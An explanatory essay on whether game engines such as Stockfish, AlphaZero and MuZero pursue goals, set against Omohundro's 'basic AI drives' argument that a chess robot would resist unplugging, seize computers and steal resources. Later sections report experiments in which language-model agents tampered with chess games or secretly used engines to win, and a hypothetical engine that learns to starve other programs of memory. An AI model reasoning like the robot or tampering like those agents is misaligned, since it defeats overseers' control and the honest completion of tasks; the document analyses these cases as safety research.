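*The result that training rewards* is a poor guide to how Stockfish plays. Its network learned to copy the scores of Leela's network and never received a reward for winning. But if Stockfish's search finds a forced checkmate, it plays the checkmate, however Leela's network would score the position, so nobody would say that its goal in a game is to agree with Leela. Winning affects Stockfish's development only through the developers' test games.

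AlphaZero's training is closer to its play, since the value network learns from the results of games. Silver and colleagues used the word "goal" in this sense when they wrote that self-play adjusted the first AlphaGo's policy towards "the correct goal of winning games". Yet the finished program guided its search with the original policy, which was trained to predict human moves, so a network's training target can differ from its use in the program.

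The score that the search maximizes predicts an engine's moves, including the bad ones, much better than the goal of winning does. An engine that gives up four pawns and then loses its queen anyway has played badly if its goal is to win, but it has perfectly maximized its score at the search horizon.

AlphaGo's policy network only matches patterns from its training and doesn't compare outcomes. *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous writer faul_sname, calls the network an "adaptation executor". The writer had taken AlphaGo as a demonstration of choosing by consequences, and was startled by how much better it played with the policy network than without it.

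Most of the replies explained that the policy narrows the search. Without it, AlphaGo could run the value network on every legal move, but that would take up to 361 passes instead of the policy's one. In an example from the AlphaGo paper, the policy assigned a probability of 35% to the move the search chose, compared with less than 0.3% for an even spread over the board. One commenter added that a move can be worth examining even if it doesn't look good. Some kinds of move usually fail but are occasionally brilliant, and a policy trained on how often the search visits each move, as AlphaZero's is, can learn to propose them.

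AlphaZero's policy limits which outcomes the program compares, but it doesn't give the program a second goal. If the policy gives a winning move a very low probability, the search may never visit that move, and its outcome then has no effect on the choice. AlphaZero picks the best of the moves it has examined, and its training largely determines which ones it examines.

Arguments about risk depend on whether a system has a preference that would carry over to new situations. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrates this in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, and the other looks up each move in a huge table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax program still plays perfectly, but the table's moves are now terrible. On this view, saying that a system has a goal means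 predicting what it will do in situations it hasn't encountered. The claim that an AI would stop people from switching it off is a prediction of this kind.

Stockfish would pass Shah's test only in part. Suppose a programmer changed its code so that giving checkmate lost the game. The search would apply the new rule to every finished game it reached, but the network would still give high scores to positions that are good under the old rule. Stockfish would therefore play for an ordinary advantage until its search began to reach finished games. AlphaZero would have the same problem until someone retrained it, and its policy would also keep favoring the old moves. The transformer that plays grandmaster-level blitz without search would do worst, because no step in its computation could apply the new rule. Shah's minimax program adapts completely only because tic-tac-toe is small enough to search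 to the end.

Shah also warns that people may say a system pursues a goal only because they have no better model of it. This is less of a concern with Stockfish, because anyone can read its code and see that it compares moves only by the chess positions they lead to.

### What AlphaGo's narrow wins reveal

Players can win at Go by any number of points, so the winning margin can help show what an engine's search maximizes. In May 2017 AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then China's top player, in Wuzhen. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go* reports that AlphaGo won the first of three games by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The game was less close than that margin suggests, because AlphaGo maximizes its chances of winning and not the size of the win, as Hassabis explains in Engadget's *Google’s AlphaGo AI defeats the world’s best human Go player*.

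To see the difference, suppose a program is choosing between move A, which wins by half a point 99% of the time, and move B, which wins by 20 points 95% of the time. If either move fails, the program loses by 10 points.

| | Chance of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 99% | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.4 points |
| Move B | 95% | 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 10 = 18.5 points |

A program that maximizes points plays B, and AlphaGo plays A.

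Some of AlphaGo's small margins came from giving up points without making the win any safer. In games that AlphaGo played against itself, the professional Michael Redmond noticed that the winning side sometimes let a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point near the end. By then the win was certain either way. If every reasonable move wins, they all have nearly the same value, so the search doesn't favor the ones that keep more points.

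AlphaGo's play from behind also fits an objective that counts only wins. In the game it lost to Lee Sedol, it made some moves that looked plainly bad. Under that objective, a large loss is no worse than a small one, so a gamble that will probably enlarge the loss has no downside. These moves are weaker evidence, because a search that merely postpones a loss can produce similar ones.

Changing an engine's objective changes how it plays. Leela Zero, a Go program that follows AlphaGo Zero's design, has an objective that counts only wins. SAI, a later program that also models the score, wastes fewer points.

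Training could have produced a program that pursued points instead of winning, because the two go together in almost every game of Go. AlphaGo's games rule this out, since it gives points away when they don't affect the result. However, its training and its search both count only wins, so the games can't show which of the two explains its behaviour.

### Whether AlphaZero optimizes its reward

That question is part of a wider dispute over reinforcement learning. Textbooks often say that a system trained this way learns to maximize its reward, the number that scores its behaviour in training. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. In many training methods, the reward only controls how the network's weights change. A simple version of the rule is

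Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, α is a small step size, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in situation s. The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely. If R is +1, the network becomes more likely to repeat the action, and if R is −1, less likely. AlphaGo's developers used a rule like this to improve a copy of its policy through self-play. The rule does not require the network to represent reward.

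Under Turner's strict test, a system optimizes reward if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Suppose a robot learned to put away rubbish because a person pressed a reward button when it did so. If it kept putting away rubbish and ignored the button, it would not count as optimizing reward. Turner expects most trained systems to be like that robot, but later limited the argument to methods that learn without planning through a model.

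AlphaZero plans through a model, and Gwern Branwen treats it as an obvious exception. With enough simulations, its search tree would become the complete game tree, with a true result at the end of every line, and errors in the network's forecasts would no longer matter. Branwen sees the network as a store of earlier search results that saves time, and the program as a whole as optimizing the reward. The program gives up pieces or territory if that makes a win more likely.

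Turner disagreed, arguing that a search that relies on a learned evaluation may be optimizing something that was only correlated with reward in training, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger". Turner would accept that AlphaZero optimizes reward if most of its strength came from searching through to actual game results.

The search often reaches real game results near a checkmate, as in the puzzles where Leela's search found sacrifices that its network had rejected, but almost never at the start of a game. Branwen is right about unlimited search and about the ends of games, but for most of a real game the engine depends on the network's forecasts. AlphaGo's small winning margins are evidence against one of the stand-ins that Turner had in mind, but not against stranger ones.

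*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later LessWrong discussion, includes an answer with two more arguments for Branwen's side. The first is that the selection rule favours moves with high estimated results. The second relies on rollouts, which AlphaZero doesn't use.

The other argument is that training without any planning can still produce a network that tracks reward. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A network with no memory learns to pull the left lever. If someone stops its training and moves the reward to the right lever, it keeps pulling the left one forever. A network that remembers its recent rewards, and has trained on many such switches, pulls the left lever perhaps five times without success and then changes to the right, even though its weights stay fixed. The same training rule produced both networks,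 so the training method alone doesn't determine what a system optimizes. The look-ahead that researchers found inside Leela's network is a similar case.

For AlphaZero, part of the dispute has no practical consequences. Turner distinguishes winning from reward, but in chess the two always coincide. The rules code gives +1 to every won game and to nothing else, and no legal move changes how it does this. Turner's test needs a choice between the reward and the task, which never arises in chess.

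### The domain of the description

Critics and defenders of MIRI's example largely agree about what happens on the board, but disagree about how far the description "trying to win" is supposed to reach. An engine might prefer to win by any means available, or it might prefer to choose the legal move most likely to lead to a won position. Both preferences select the same move in every chess position. Stockfish's 10 billion test games are not evidence for one over the other, because they consist only of legal moves.

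For Stockfish, people can read the code instead. Its search compares only legal moves, so the wider preference could not affect what it chooses. That preference would matter for Omohundro's imaginary chess robot, which can do things other than move pieces. The claim that Stockfish "would resist being switched off if it could" describes a different program, one that can choose actions other than chess moves.

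MIRI's argument concerns systems whose domain is the real world. One commenter on *Chess bots do not have goals* summarizes it as the claim that a superintelligence would be as relentless in that domain as Stockfish is among legal chess moves. The original poster answers that developers train every AI in a domain narrower than the world, so a preference that fits the training need not extend beyond it. The MIRI staff member replies that companies are already paying for more and more virtual training environments, and that nobody knows how realistic these have to be.

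Both sides therefore need to know how a preference learned in one domain extends to a larger one. Game engines provide almost no evidence about this. Even AlphaZero's success at both chess and shogi doesn't test it, because DeepMind trained a new network for each game.

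## What keeps the search confined to the board

Omohundro's imaginary chess robot acts beyond the board from the start. He described it in a ten-minute conference talk in March 2008 (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), after an earlier speaker had ended a lecture on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish it had been about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers were very careful.

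### The robot's reasoning

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the robot an exact goal, which is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The argument then takes four steps:

1. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games.
2. The robot can foresee this, and it chooses whatever actions it expects to lead to the most wins.
3. It therefore acts to prevent the unplugging. If it expects a person to keep trying, it acts to stop that person permanently.
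4. Its goal gives no negative weight to murder, so nothing counts against doing this.

The chess robot also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, because it would play better with more computing power and with money for chess books and tutors. It would resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that the robot acts on them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

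In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, a later version of his argument, Omohundro (2016) applies the drives to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees and bacteria. He complains that very smart people keep fighting an argument that a nine-year-old could explain. The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun disagrees and says that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, answers that no instinct is necessary, because a machine that is off can't achieve any objective.

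A chess engine also can't win if it is switched off, yet engines don't resist being switched off. The argument must therefore assume something about the robot that isn't true of Stockfish.

| The argument assumes that | Omohundro's robot | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| the system's actions can affect its power supply and resources | Yes | No, it only outputs moves |
| its model includes those effects | Yes | No, its model includes only chess positions |
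| its goal extends beyond the current game | Yes | No |
| nothing in its goal counts against harming people | Yes | Yes |

As the last row shows, Stockfish gives no more weight to human welfare than the robot does, so good values can't explain why it is harmless. The explanation must lie in the other three rows or in something the argument leaves out.

### The argument as a theorem

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's reasoning into a small mathematical model, which makes the failing assumption easier to find. They divide the universe into n regions. At each step the agent picks an action in every region, and that action and the region's present state determine its next state. Some actions require resources and some produce them, and the agent can spend in one region what it gained in another. It chooses the plan whose final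 states s₁, …, sₙ have the highest total value:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that indifference gives the agent no reason to leave the region alone. Suppose a plan gains nothing from region i, but the agent could gain resources there without any lasting loss, using only resources that the plan has to spare. The agent can then add this to its plan without lowering U. If the extra resources also permit a better action elsewhere, the agent does strictly better by taking them.

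Suppose a chess program assigns no value to the room it runs in, but the room contains a second computer it could take over. The program wins 60% of its games on one computer and would win 70% on two. A plan that includes taking the second computer has a value of 0.7 and a plan that doesn't has a value of 0.6, so the program chooses the first plan.

Stockfish meets the condition of indifference perfectly, but its only option in region 2 is to do nothing, so it can't choose the plan worth 0.7.

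The model's agent compares every plan it could carry out, so the model doesn't distinguish what an agent can do from what it can plan. That distinction matters for real programs because an engine's output channel and its search are separate pieces of code. An engine could have an output channel that its search never considers, or a search that covers things it can't affect. The channel and the search are two of six limits on an engine, and each limit blocks something different.

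### What goes out and what comes in

The first limit is the set of moves an engine can output. Most chess engines communicate through a standard protocol, which *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006) sets out. An engine waits for text commands and answers a position with a move, so it can't act on anything that doesn't respond to chess moves.

If a programmer removed only the limit on Stockfish's output and gave it a command that could start other programs, Stockfish would never use the command. Its search compares the legal moves listed by the rules code, and the new command isn't on that list. In Stockfish, the narrow output is therefore a second barrier, after the list of legal moves.

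The second limit is what an engine observes. Stockfish receives a position, the time on the clocks and its settings. It gets no information about who is playing, what else the computer is doing, or whether someone is about to close it. It is also easy to close. *UCI engine communication*, part of the documentation for the widely used programming library python-chess, recommends sending the engine a quit command and, if that fails, having the operating system end the process, by force if necessary. None of these steps appears in the search as a position to evaluate.

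If a programmer connected a camera to Stockfish and changed nothing else, the pictures would have no effect, because no part of the program uses them. A network trained with the camera might learn that tired-looking opponents miss tactics and give higher values to complicated positions against them, but the program would still only choose among moves.

### What the model of the rules contains

The third limit is the model the search uses to look ahead. This model is the code for the rules of chess, which returns only chess positions, so the search can't evaluate being switched off as a bad outcome or look for moves that avoid it.

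*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, bases its whole reply to Omohundro on the limits of a chess program's search space. It argues that people define this space and that the program's goal has no meaning outside it. More computing power would let the program search further within the same space, but in this view it is "impossible by definition" for the program to step outside.

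The post also agrees that a chess program would find Omohundro's tactics if its search included actions beyond the game, and compares this to teaching chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill people. But it says that assuming such a search space begs the question. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes "actions in the world", so the robot has the wider search space by definition, just as the chess program lacks it by definition. The remaining disagreement is about which kind of system people will build.

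Removing this limit alone would have larger effects than removing either of the first two. If a program could still output only chess moves but searched with a perfect simulator of the room instead of the rules, it would choose moves for everything they lead to, including their effects on people. It might play a weaker move because the simulator showed that this opponent would panic in response.

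The narrow output would still greatly restrict the program. A choice among 32 legal moves can carry at most 5 bits, since 2⁵ is 32. Over 40 moves, that is 200 bits, or about 25 characters of ordinary text. A program that used its moves as a code would also play terrible chess. But a person watching could react to the moves in ways the program had foreseen.

### When the objective ends

The fourth limit is that an engine's objective ends with the current game, so nothing after that game has any value to it. The objective of Omohundro's robot, by contrast, counts all future wins. If the robot plays 20 games a day and wins 90% of them, a day is worth 18 wins and a year is worth 6,570. One game matters little compared with another year of play, so the robot can give up many wins now to protect its power supply.

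Giving Stockfish the robot's objective and changing nothing else would hardly affect its play, because no chess move keeps the computer running longer. At most, the engine might play for quicker wins to leave time for more games.

This limit also protects people less than it seems to. A system with the robot's abilities and a one-game objective would still have a reason to keep people from unplugging it before the game ended. Its conflict with people would be shorter, but it could still do a lot of harm in that time.

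In the 2008 talk, Omohundro warned about a different flaw in an objective. A chess robot probably has a memory register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing chess. Stockfish's search also maximizes a number in the computer's memory, but overwriting that number isn't a legal move, and the search never considers it.

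### Hardware and memory

The fifth limit is fixed computing resources. The user sets Stockfish's threads and the size of its transposition table. The Chessprogramming wiki lists 10 bytes per entry, so one gigabyte holds about 100 million positions, and a fast computer can fill that within seconds. Getting more memory isn't among the options the search compares.

A programmer could remove this limit by having Stockfish claim every free thread and all free memory when it starts. It would then slow down everything else on the computer, as badly written programs often do, and users would put the limit back. The search would play no part in removing or restoring the limit. Engines ration only one resource themselves, the time on the clock, and they do that with hand-written code too.

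The sixth limit is that an engine doesn't learn once people are using it. Playing doesn't change the weights of Stockfish's network. Its transposition table can carry over between games, but the table holds only chess positions and their scores. The forum user corres points out in *How often do engines clear their hash memory* that the table empties only when the display program announces a new game, which may affect the results of automatic matches with many games in a row.

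Without learning, an engine can't find out by trial and error that something outside the rules affects its results. If this limit alone were removed, the engine would adapt to its regular opponents, much as the program that beat KataGo learned to exploit one fixed network. It could also pick up habits that work for reasons nobody wrote into the model, because learning by trial and error needs only a connection between what the program does and how often it wins. The program doesn't have to represent the cause. Removing the sixth limit, unlike the others, therefore opens a possible way around the third.

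### Subgoals that stay on the board

Engines do have very strong instrumental subgoals. Nearly every plan in chess goes better with an extra rook, so engines win material whenever they safely can. They put pieces where they have many moves, because mobility keeps more plans available. They protect their king from the first moves, since a checkmated player can't carry out any plan. These subgoals correspond closely to Omohundro's drives for resources, options and self-protection. The match is even closer in shogi, where players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

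Deep Blue's designers wrote these subgoals into its evaluation function, whereas AlphaZero learned to value its pieces and its king's safety because they helped it win games against itself. According to the argument, this is how subgoals should arise. The search can also produce them without the evaluation. For example, an engine keeps its queen if losing it leads to defeat in every line the engine examines.

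The subgoals remain means to winning. An engine that would normally protect its queen gives it up at once if that forces checkmate. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that extra resources never hurt, which is mostly but not always true in chess. A piece can block its own side, and a losing player may escape with a draw by having no legal move left.

All these subgoals concern objects in the game. The king is a piece that the rules code tracks, and keeping it safe does not protect the computer. Closing the program in the middle of an attack does not make the king any less safe. Engines are good evidence that a strong search for one outcome produces subgoals of the kind Omohundro described. They are also evidence that those subgoals extend only to states that the search can represent or that training can reward.

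### What Stockfish does with an impossible position

Stockfish 19 shows the limit of this domain when someone gives it a position that makes no sense. Before searching, it checks the text that describes the position, called a FEN string. If the check fails, Stockfish prints the command and the reason for the failure, then exits immediately.

By Omohundro's argument, exiting on bad input is odd behaviour for a program that is trying to win at chess, because a program that has exited plays no more games. Omohundro's robot would treat the bad input as an obstacle and look for a way to carry on. In Stockfish, a few lines of code that run before the search trigger the exit, so nothing compares the value of exiting with the value of continuing. This doesn't show that the search would accept a shutdown if it could evaluate one.

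Stockfish's check for unsupported positions is recent. An older FAQ for the engine, *Frequently Asked Questions*, warns that Stockfish may crash on illegal positions. Full validation was complicated to write, and the protocol had no established way to report such an error, so the developers left the job to the display program. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949* (2026) includes the programmer Tomasz Sobczyk's notes on the change. The code now separates text it can't read from positions it can read but doesn't support. Sobczyk decided which positions to support by whether the engine can handle them correctly, not by whether they are legal. Stockfish therefore still searches some positions that could never arise in a real game.

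The old crashes are more revealing than the new error message because a program that crashes has done something its model of chess doesn't describe. The rules code computes what happens to the pieces, but running it also uses memory and processor time, and it can fail in ways that affect the computer. The search does consider only chess moves, but that description leaves out some of what the program does.

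### A search that learns to exhaust memory

Gwern Branwen used this gap to answer the claim that a chess search would never hit upon killing other programs. In Branwen's scenario, a program like AlphaZero learns to kill other programs even though it can output only moves and has no representation of other programs. In a loose precedent, an evolved program won an old tic-tac-toe contest by making the board so large that its rivals ran out of memory and crashed.

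In one hypothetical scenario, a game engine learns through training to take memory from other programs on its computer. A tree search uses more memory as its tree grows. If the computer runs out, the operating system closes a program to free some, and on Linux this is sometimes a program other than the one using too much. The search can then use the freed memory to grow a larger tree, which improves its play. AlphaZero's network influences whether the tree grows wide or deep. If training games with a very wide early search tend to end in wins, training will reinforce whatever in the network produced that search. Eventually the engine would fill the memory early in the game, the operating system would close other programs, and the engine would play the rest of the game with more memory.

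Several things have to be true at once for this to work:

- The search has no working limit on its memory.
- The operating system closes other programs and spares the engine.
- Those programs were using enough memory to matter.
- The improvement is large and regular enough for training to detect.

Branwen concedes that the last condition might fail for AlphaZero, because the results might be only noise to its network. A variant whose network directly controls how the search tree grows would be more likely to meet it.

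AlphaZero's published settings make the scenario even less likely. In training, it ran exactly 800 simulations per move, so extra memory would not have let it run more. Those searches also needed little memory. With about 32 moves per position, four stored numbers per move and four bytes per number, each position takes roughly 512 bytes, and 800 positions take 0.4 megabytes. By the same estimate, the 32 million positions that AlphaZero could search for its first move in a match would need about 16 gigabytes. That could exhaust a computer's memory, but AlphaZero didn't learn from its matches. In self-play, both sides also use the same program, so extra memory would help the opponent just as much.

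The simplest remedy is to cap the program's memory, as Stockfish does with its fixed table. Another is to change how the network controls the tree. One reply to Branwen called the scenario a case of a *leaky abstraction*, a simplified description that hides details which still affect the outcome. Leaky abstractions cause many computer security problems, including failures of encryption schemes with correct mathematical proofs. The writer concluded that grand theorems about goal-directed systems would not have helped, but a programmer who thought about memory could have prevented the problem. Another participant drew the more worrying lesson that people shouldn't treat a powerful process as safe just because it doesn't resemble their picture of a dangerous one.

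Both conclusions seem right. The scenario refutes "impossible by definition", because a program can affect things that its search space doesn't contain. But the program it describes is still far from Omohundro's robot. It has one fixed trick, which it found by chance over millions of games. It couldn't adapt if someone installed more memory or capped how much it could use, or plan a second step against a person who intervened.

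Engine development carries a related risk. Stockfish's developers judge a change by playing the new version against the old one, so if both ran on the same computer, a change that slowed the old version down would look like an improvement. But people write these changes and can read the code.

### Language models that play chess with a computer at hand

The evidence on systems without the first three limits comes from experiments. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told seven language models to win at chess against Stockfish. The models worked as agents with access to the computer environment that ran the game and a text box for writing down their reasoning. None of them could hope to beat Stockfish by playing chess. TIME reported that the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February 2025.

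OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models didn't try unless the researchers gave them hints. In one trial it was losing, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

The exact rates mean little because companies change their models without notice. o1-preview tampered more often in preliminary tests, which the researchers excluded after its rate fell. DeepSeek's service was overloaded at the time, so R1 had less time to reason. Two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, didn't tamper at all, possibly because the company had tightened their safeguards.

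Critics also objected to the word "hacking". A programmer testing Stockfish might edit a game file without doing anything wrong, and the instructions didn't clearly rule it out. Later experiments support part of this objection. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a newer chess test by Dean Valentine, which forbids getting moves from a chess engine, but changed one sentence of the instructions. The original sentence said that the test measured the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do by its own play. The new one mentioned only "other players".

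| Model | Used the engine, original wording | Used the engine, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the drop for GPT-6 Astra is too large to be due to chance. Palisade's task was just as hopeless, so some of the models it tested may have concluded that ordinary chess was not what the researchers wanted.

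Some agents also cheat when winning is possible. In their own benchmark, Phan and colleagues started the agents in winning positions in chess and Go, and described the event as a tournament to test their playing ability. Grok 4.7 cheated in every game, GPT-6 Sol in 82%, GPT-6 Astra in 25% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. These instructions didn't explicitly forbid help from an engine either. When the researchers added "Don't cheat!" to the chess version, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 stopped cheating completely, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of its games.

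Whether any of this counts as cheating matters for judging the models, but much less for explaining why engines are harmless. In every version, some agents considered an action outside the game and took it because it would help them win. Stockfish, the opponent in the Palisade trials, also had the task of winning the game, but it neither considered nor took such an action.

| Limit | Stockfish | Language-model agent |
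|---|---|---|
| Output | A chess move | Commands to the computer that runs the game |
| Observation | Position, clocks and settings | The game and whatever the commands return |
| Model | The rules of chess, as code | Whatever the network learned about chess, computers and people |
| Objective | The result of one game | An instruction to win one game |
| Computing resources | The user sets them | The researchers and the company set them |
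| Learning from its own games | None after release | None during the test |

The last three rows are nearly the same for both systems. A one-game objective, fixed hardware and a lack of learning did not confine the agents to the board, so these limits are probably not what confines Stockfish either. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because a language model differs from a chess engine in many ways besides its limits. It also doesn't test Omohundro's more dramatic predictions. The agents tampered with a game, but the tests gave them no chance to resist being unplugged.

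Another experiment, *LLM CHESS* (2025), restores one of the missing limits. Language models play through an intermediary program that accepts only three requests: show the board, list the legal moves, and make a move. The models still contain everything they learned about files and operating systems and could presumably describe several ways to tamper with a game, but they have no way to carry any of them out. The narrow output is the main barrier here, while in Stockfish it is only a second one, and it is only as reliable as the intermediary's code.

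## MuZero: searching over learned rules

Stockfish and AlphaZero look ahead with hand-coded rules, so their searches reach only legal positions. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), looks ahead with a learned model instead. Its developers wanted to use tree search on problems such as robotics, where nobody can write down exact rules. They tested MuZero on Go, chess and shogi, where AlphaZero had set the standard, and on 57 Atari 2600 video games.

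In an Atari game, MuZero receives the picture on the screen and the points it scores. Most earlier programs that planned in such games learned to predict the whole next screen. In MuZero's input format, a screen has 96 × 96 pixels in three colours, or 27,648 numbers, most of which don't affect the choice of action. MuZero predicts only what its search needs: the points an action will score, the most promising next actions and the value of the resulting situation. In *MuZero*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) compare this to knowing that an umbrella will keep you dry, which is more useful than modelling the raindrops.

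### Three networks

MuZero consists of three networks. In the equations below, k counts the steps that the program looks ahead, starting from 0 for the present.

- The *representation* network h turns the observations so far into a latent state, the list of numbers that stands for the current situation: s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The *dynamics* network g takes a latent state and an action, and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward: rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
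- The *prediction* network f takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value: pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ).

The reward is the number of points an action scores. Board games have no points before the end, so their only reward is the final result of −1, 0 or 1.

The prediction network does the same job as AlphaZero's network but takes a latent state as input instead of a board. The dynamics network is the learned model that replaces the rules. It takes the current latent state and a move, and returns another latent state, which the program treats as the position after the move.

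In chess, each latent state consists of 256 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, or 16,384 numbers. In Atari, each consists of 256 grids of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers. The representation network in Atari takes as input the last 32 screens and the 32 actions that led to them. The actions are included because they don't always have a visible effect.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose MuZero has to choose a chess move using 800 simulations. Its search closely follows AlphaZero's, so the differences are easy to mark.

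1. *Encode.* The representation network turns the recent positions into the latent state s₀. This happens once per decision. The program that runs the actual game supplies a list of legal moves, and MuZero rules out all others. AlphaZero gets this list from its rules code.
2. *Select.* Each simulation follows the moves with the highest scores down the tree, as in AlphaZero. Earlier simulations have already stored the latent states and rewards along this path.
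3. *Expand.* The simulation reaches a move that the search hasn't tried yet. AlphaZero would call the rules code here to work out the next position. MuZero runs the dynamics network and stores the latent state and reward that it returns.
4. *Evaluate.* AlphaZero would call the rules code again to check whether the game is over and, if so, use the actual result. MuZero skips this check and always uses the prediction network's value.
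5. *Add the next moves.* AlphaZero would use the rules code to remove illegal moves. MuZero adds every move on its fixed list, legal or not, with the probability that the policy gives it.
6. *Back up.* MuZero updates the averages along the path, as AlphaZero does, but includes any rewards it predicted on the way.

MuZero's code excludes illegal moves only at the first ply of the search. The search still rarely considers them at later plies, because the network trains only on games with legal moves and soon learns to give illegal ones very low probabilities.

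MuZero's search can also continue past the end of a game. During training, Schrittwieser and colleagues treated a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network learned to keep predicting the same result. If the search finds a checkmate, it can keep considering moves for both sides, but it should still value the position as a win.

When its search reaches the end of a game, MuZero therefore has only a prediction of the result, whereas AlphaZero gets the certain result from the rules. In chess puzzles, Leela's search could correct its network's mistakes by reaching a checkmate, which the rules code detects. MuZero's search can do the same only if its network has learned to recognise the checkmate.

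Atari also required changing how the search compares values. AlphaZero's values always lie between −1 and 1, but a perfect game of Pong scores 21 points and MuZero's average in Atlantis is over 1.6 million. MuZero therefore rescales the values in each search, so that the lowest value found so far in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

After the last simulation, MuZero chooses a move according to the visit counts. The game program carries out the move and returns the new position, and the next search starts from there. An error in a predicted latent state can spoil one decision, but it doesn't carry over into the next search.

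### How an error in the model changes a decision

In games with points, MuZero values a path of l actions by adding the predicted rewards to the value at the end:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡvₗ

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. MuZero uses 0.997 in Atari and 1 in board games. The example here uses 0.9 to make the effect easier to see.

Suppose the program is comparing two plans, each with two actions.

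| | First reward | Second reward | Final value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52 |
| Plan B | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1.5 ≈ 2.22 |

MuZero chooses plan A. But suppose the dynamics network is wrong about the second reward in A, and the action actually scores nothing. Plan A is then worth only 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, and MuZero should have chosen B, even though the search was correct given the predicted rewards and values.

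AlphaZero can make a similar mistake if its final value is wrong, but the rules code guarantees that its positions and results are right. In MuZero, all the numbers in the table are forecasts. More simulations don't necessarily help, because the search stores the predicted reward and reuses it whenever a simulation passes through that action.

Playing the game corrects some of these errors. If MuZero follows plan A, the game returns a reward of 0, and the program later trains on that result. If the network instead underestimates a good plan, the error can last longer, because the program will tend to avoid the plan and collect little evidence that the forecast was wrong. MuZero picks some of its training moves at random partly for this reason.

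### Training on an unrolled sequence

To train the networks, MuZero picks a position from a stored game and encodes it with the representation network. It then *unrolls* the model by applying the dynamics network five times in a row, each time with the next action the program played in that game. These steps produce six latent states, with a policy and a value for each, and five predicted rewards.

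The training loss compares these predictions with what happened in the stored game. Its final form appears in the supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, the version of the paper that *Nature* published in 2020. If k = 0 is the starting position, the loss is

loss = Σₖ₌₀⁵ ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) + Σₖ₌₀⁵ ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + Σₖ₌₁⁵ ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + c‖θ‖²

Each ℓ measures the error of one kind of prediction:

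- The policy pₖ should match πₖ, the share of visits that each action received when MuZero searched from the real position k steps later.
- The value vₖ should match zₖ. In board games, this is the final result. In Atari, it is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards plus the discounted value that the search gave to the situation after them.
- The reward rₖ should match uₖ, the points that the action really scored. This term is zero in board games.

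The last term discourages large weights, as in AlphaZero.

One loss trains all three networks. For example, the value v₅ depends on the representation network that produced s₀, five passes through the dynamics network, and the prediction network. If v₅ is wrong, training adjusts the weights of all three. The dynamics network therefore learns to produce latent states that lead to good forecasts several steps later.

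No term in the loss compares a latent state with the real position. After three moves in a chess game, the latent state s₃ doesn't have to record where the pieces stand, and the program has no network for turning it back into a board. If two Go positions differ only in a corner that can no longer affect the game, the network can represent them with the same numbers. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the program can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

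The loss only requires that planning with the latent states gives the same policies, values and rewards as the real game. Researchers call a model with the right rewards and values *value equivalent*. The loss applies only to situations that occur in training, and only up to five steps ahead.

### What still comes from the programmers

DeepMind's announcement says that MuZero masters its games without needing to be told the rules. This is true of its search after the first ply. But the program plays all its training games in an environment that someone else has written, and that environment applies the full rules to every move. It supplies four things:

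- *The legal moves in the current position.* MuZero never has to find out by trial and error that a bishop can't move like a knight.
- *Rewards and results.* Hand-written code decides who has won or how many points an action scores.
- *The set of actions.* Chess has a fixed list of moves, and Atari has 18 combinations of joystick and button.
- *The end of an episode.* The environment stops the game when it is over, and training uses that information.

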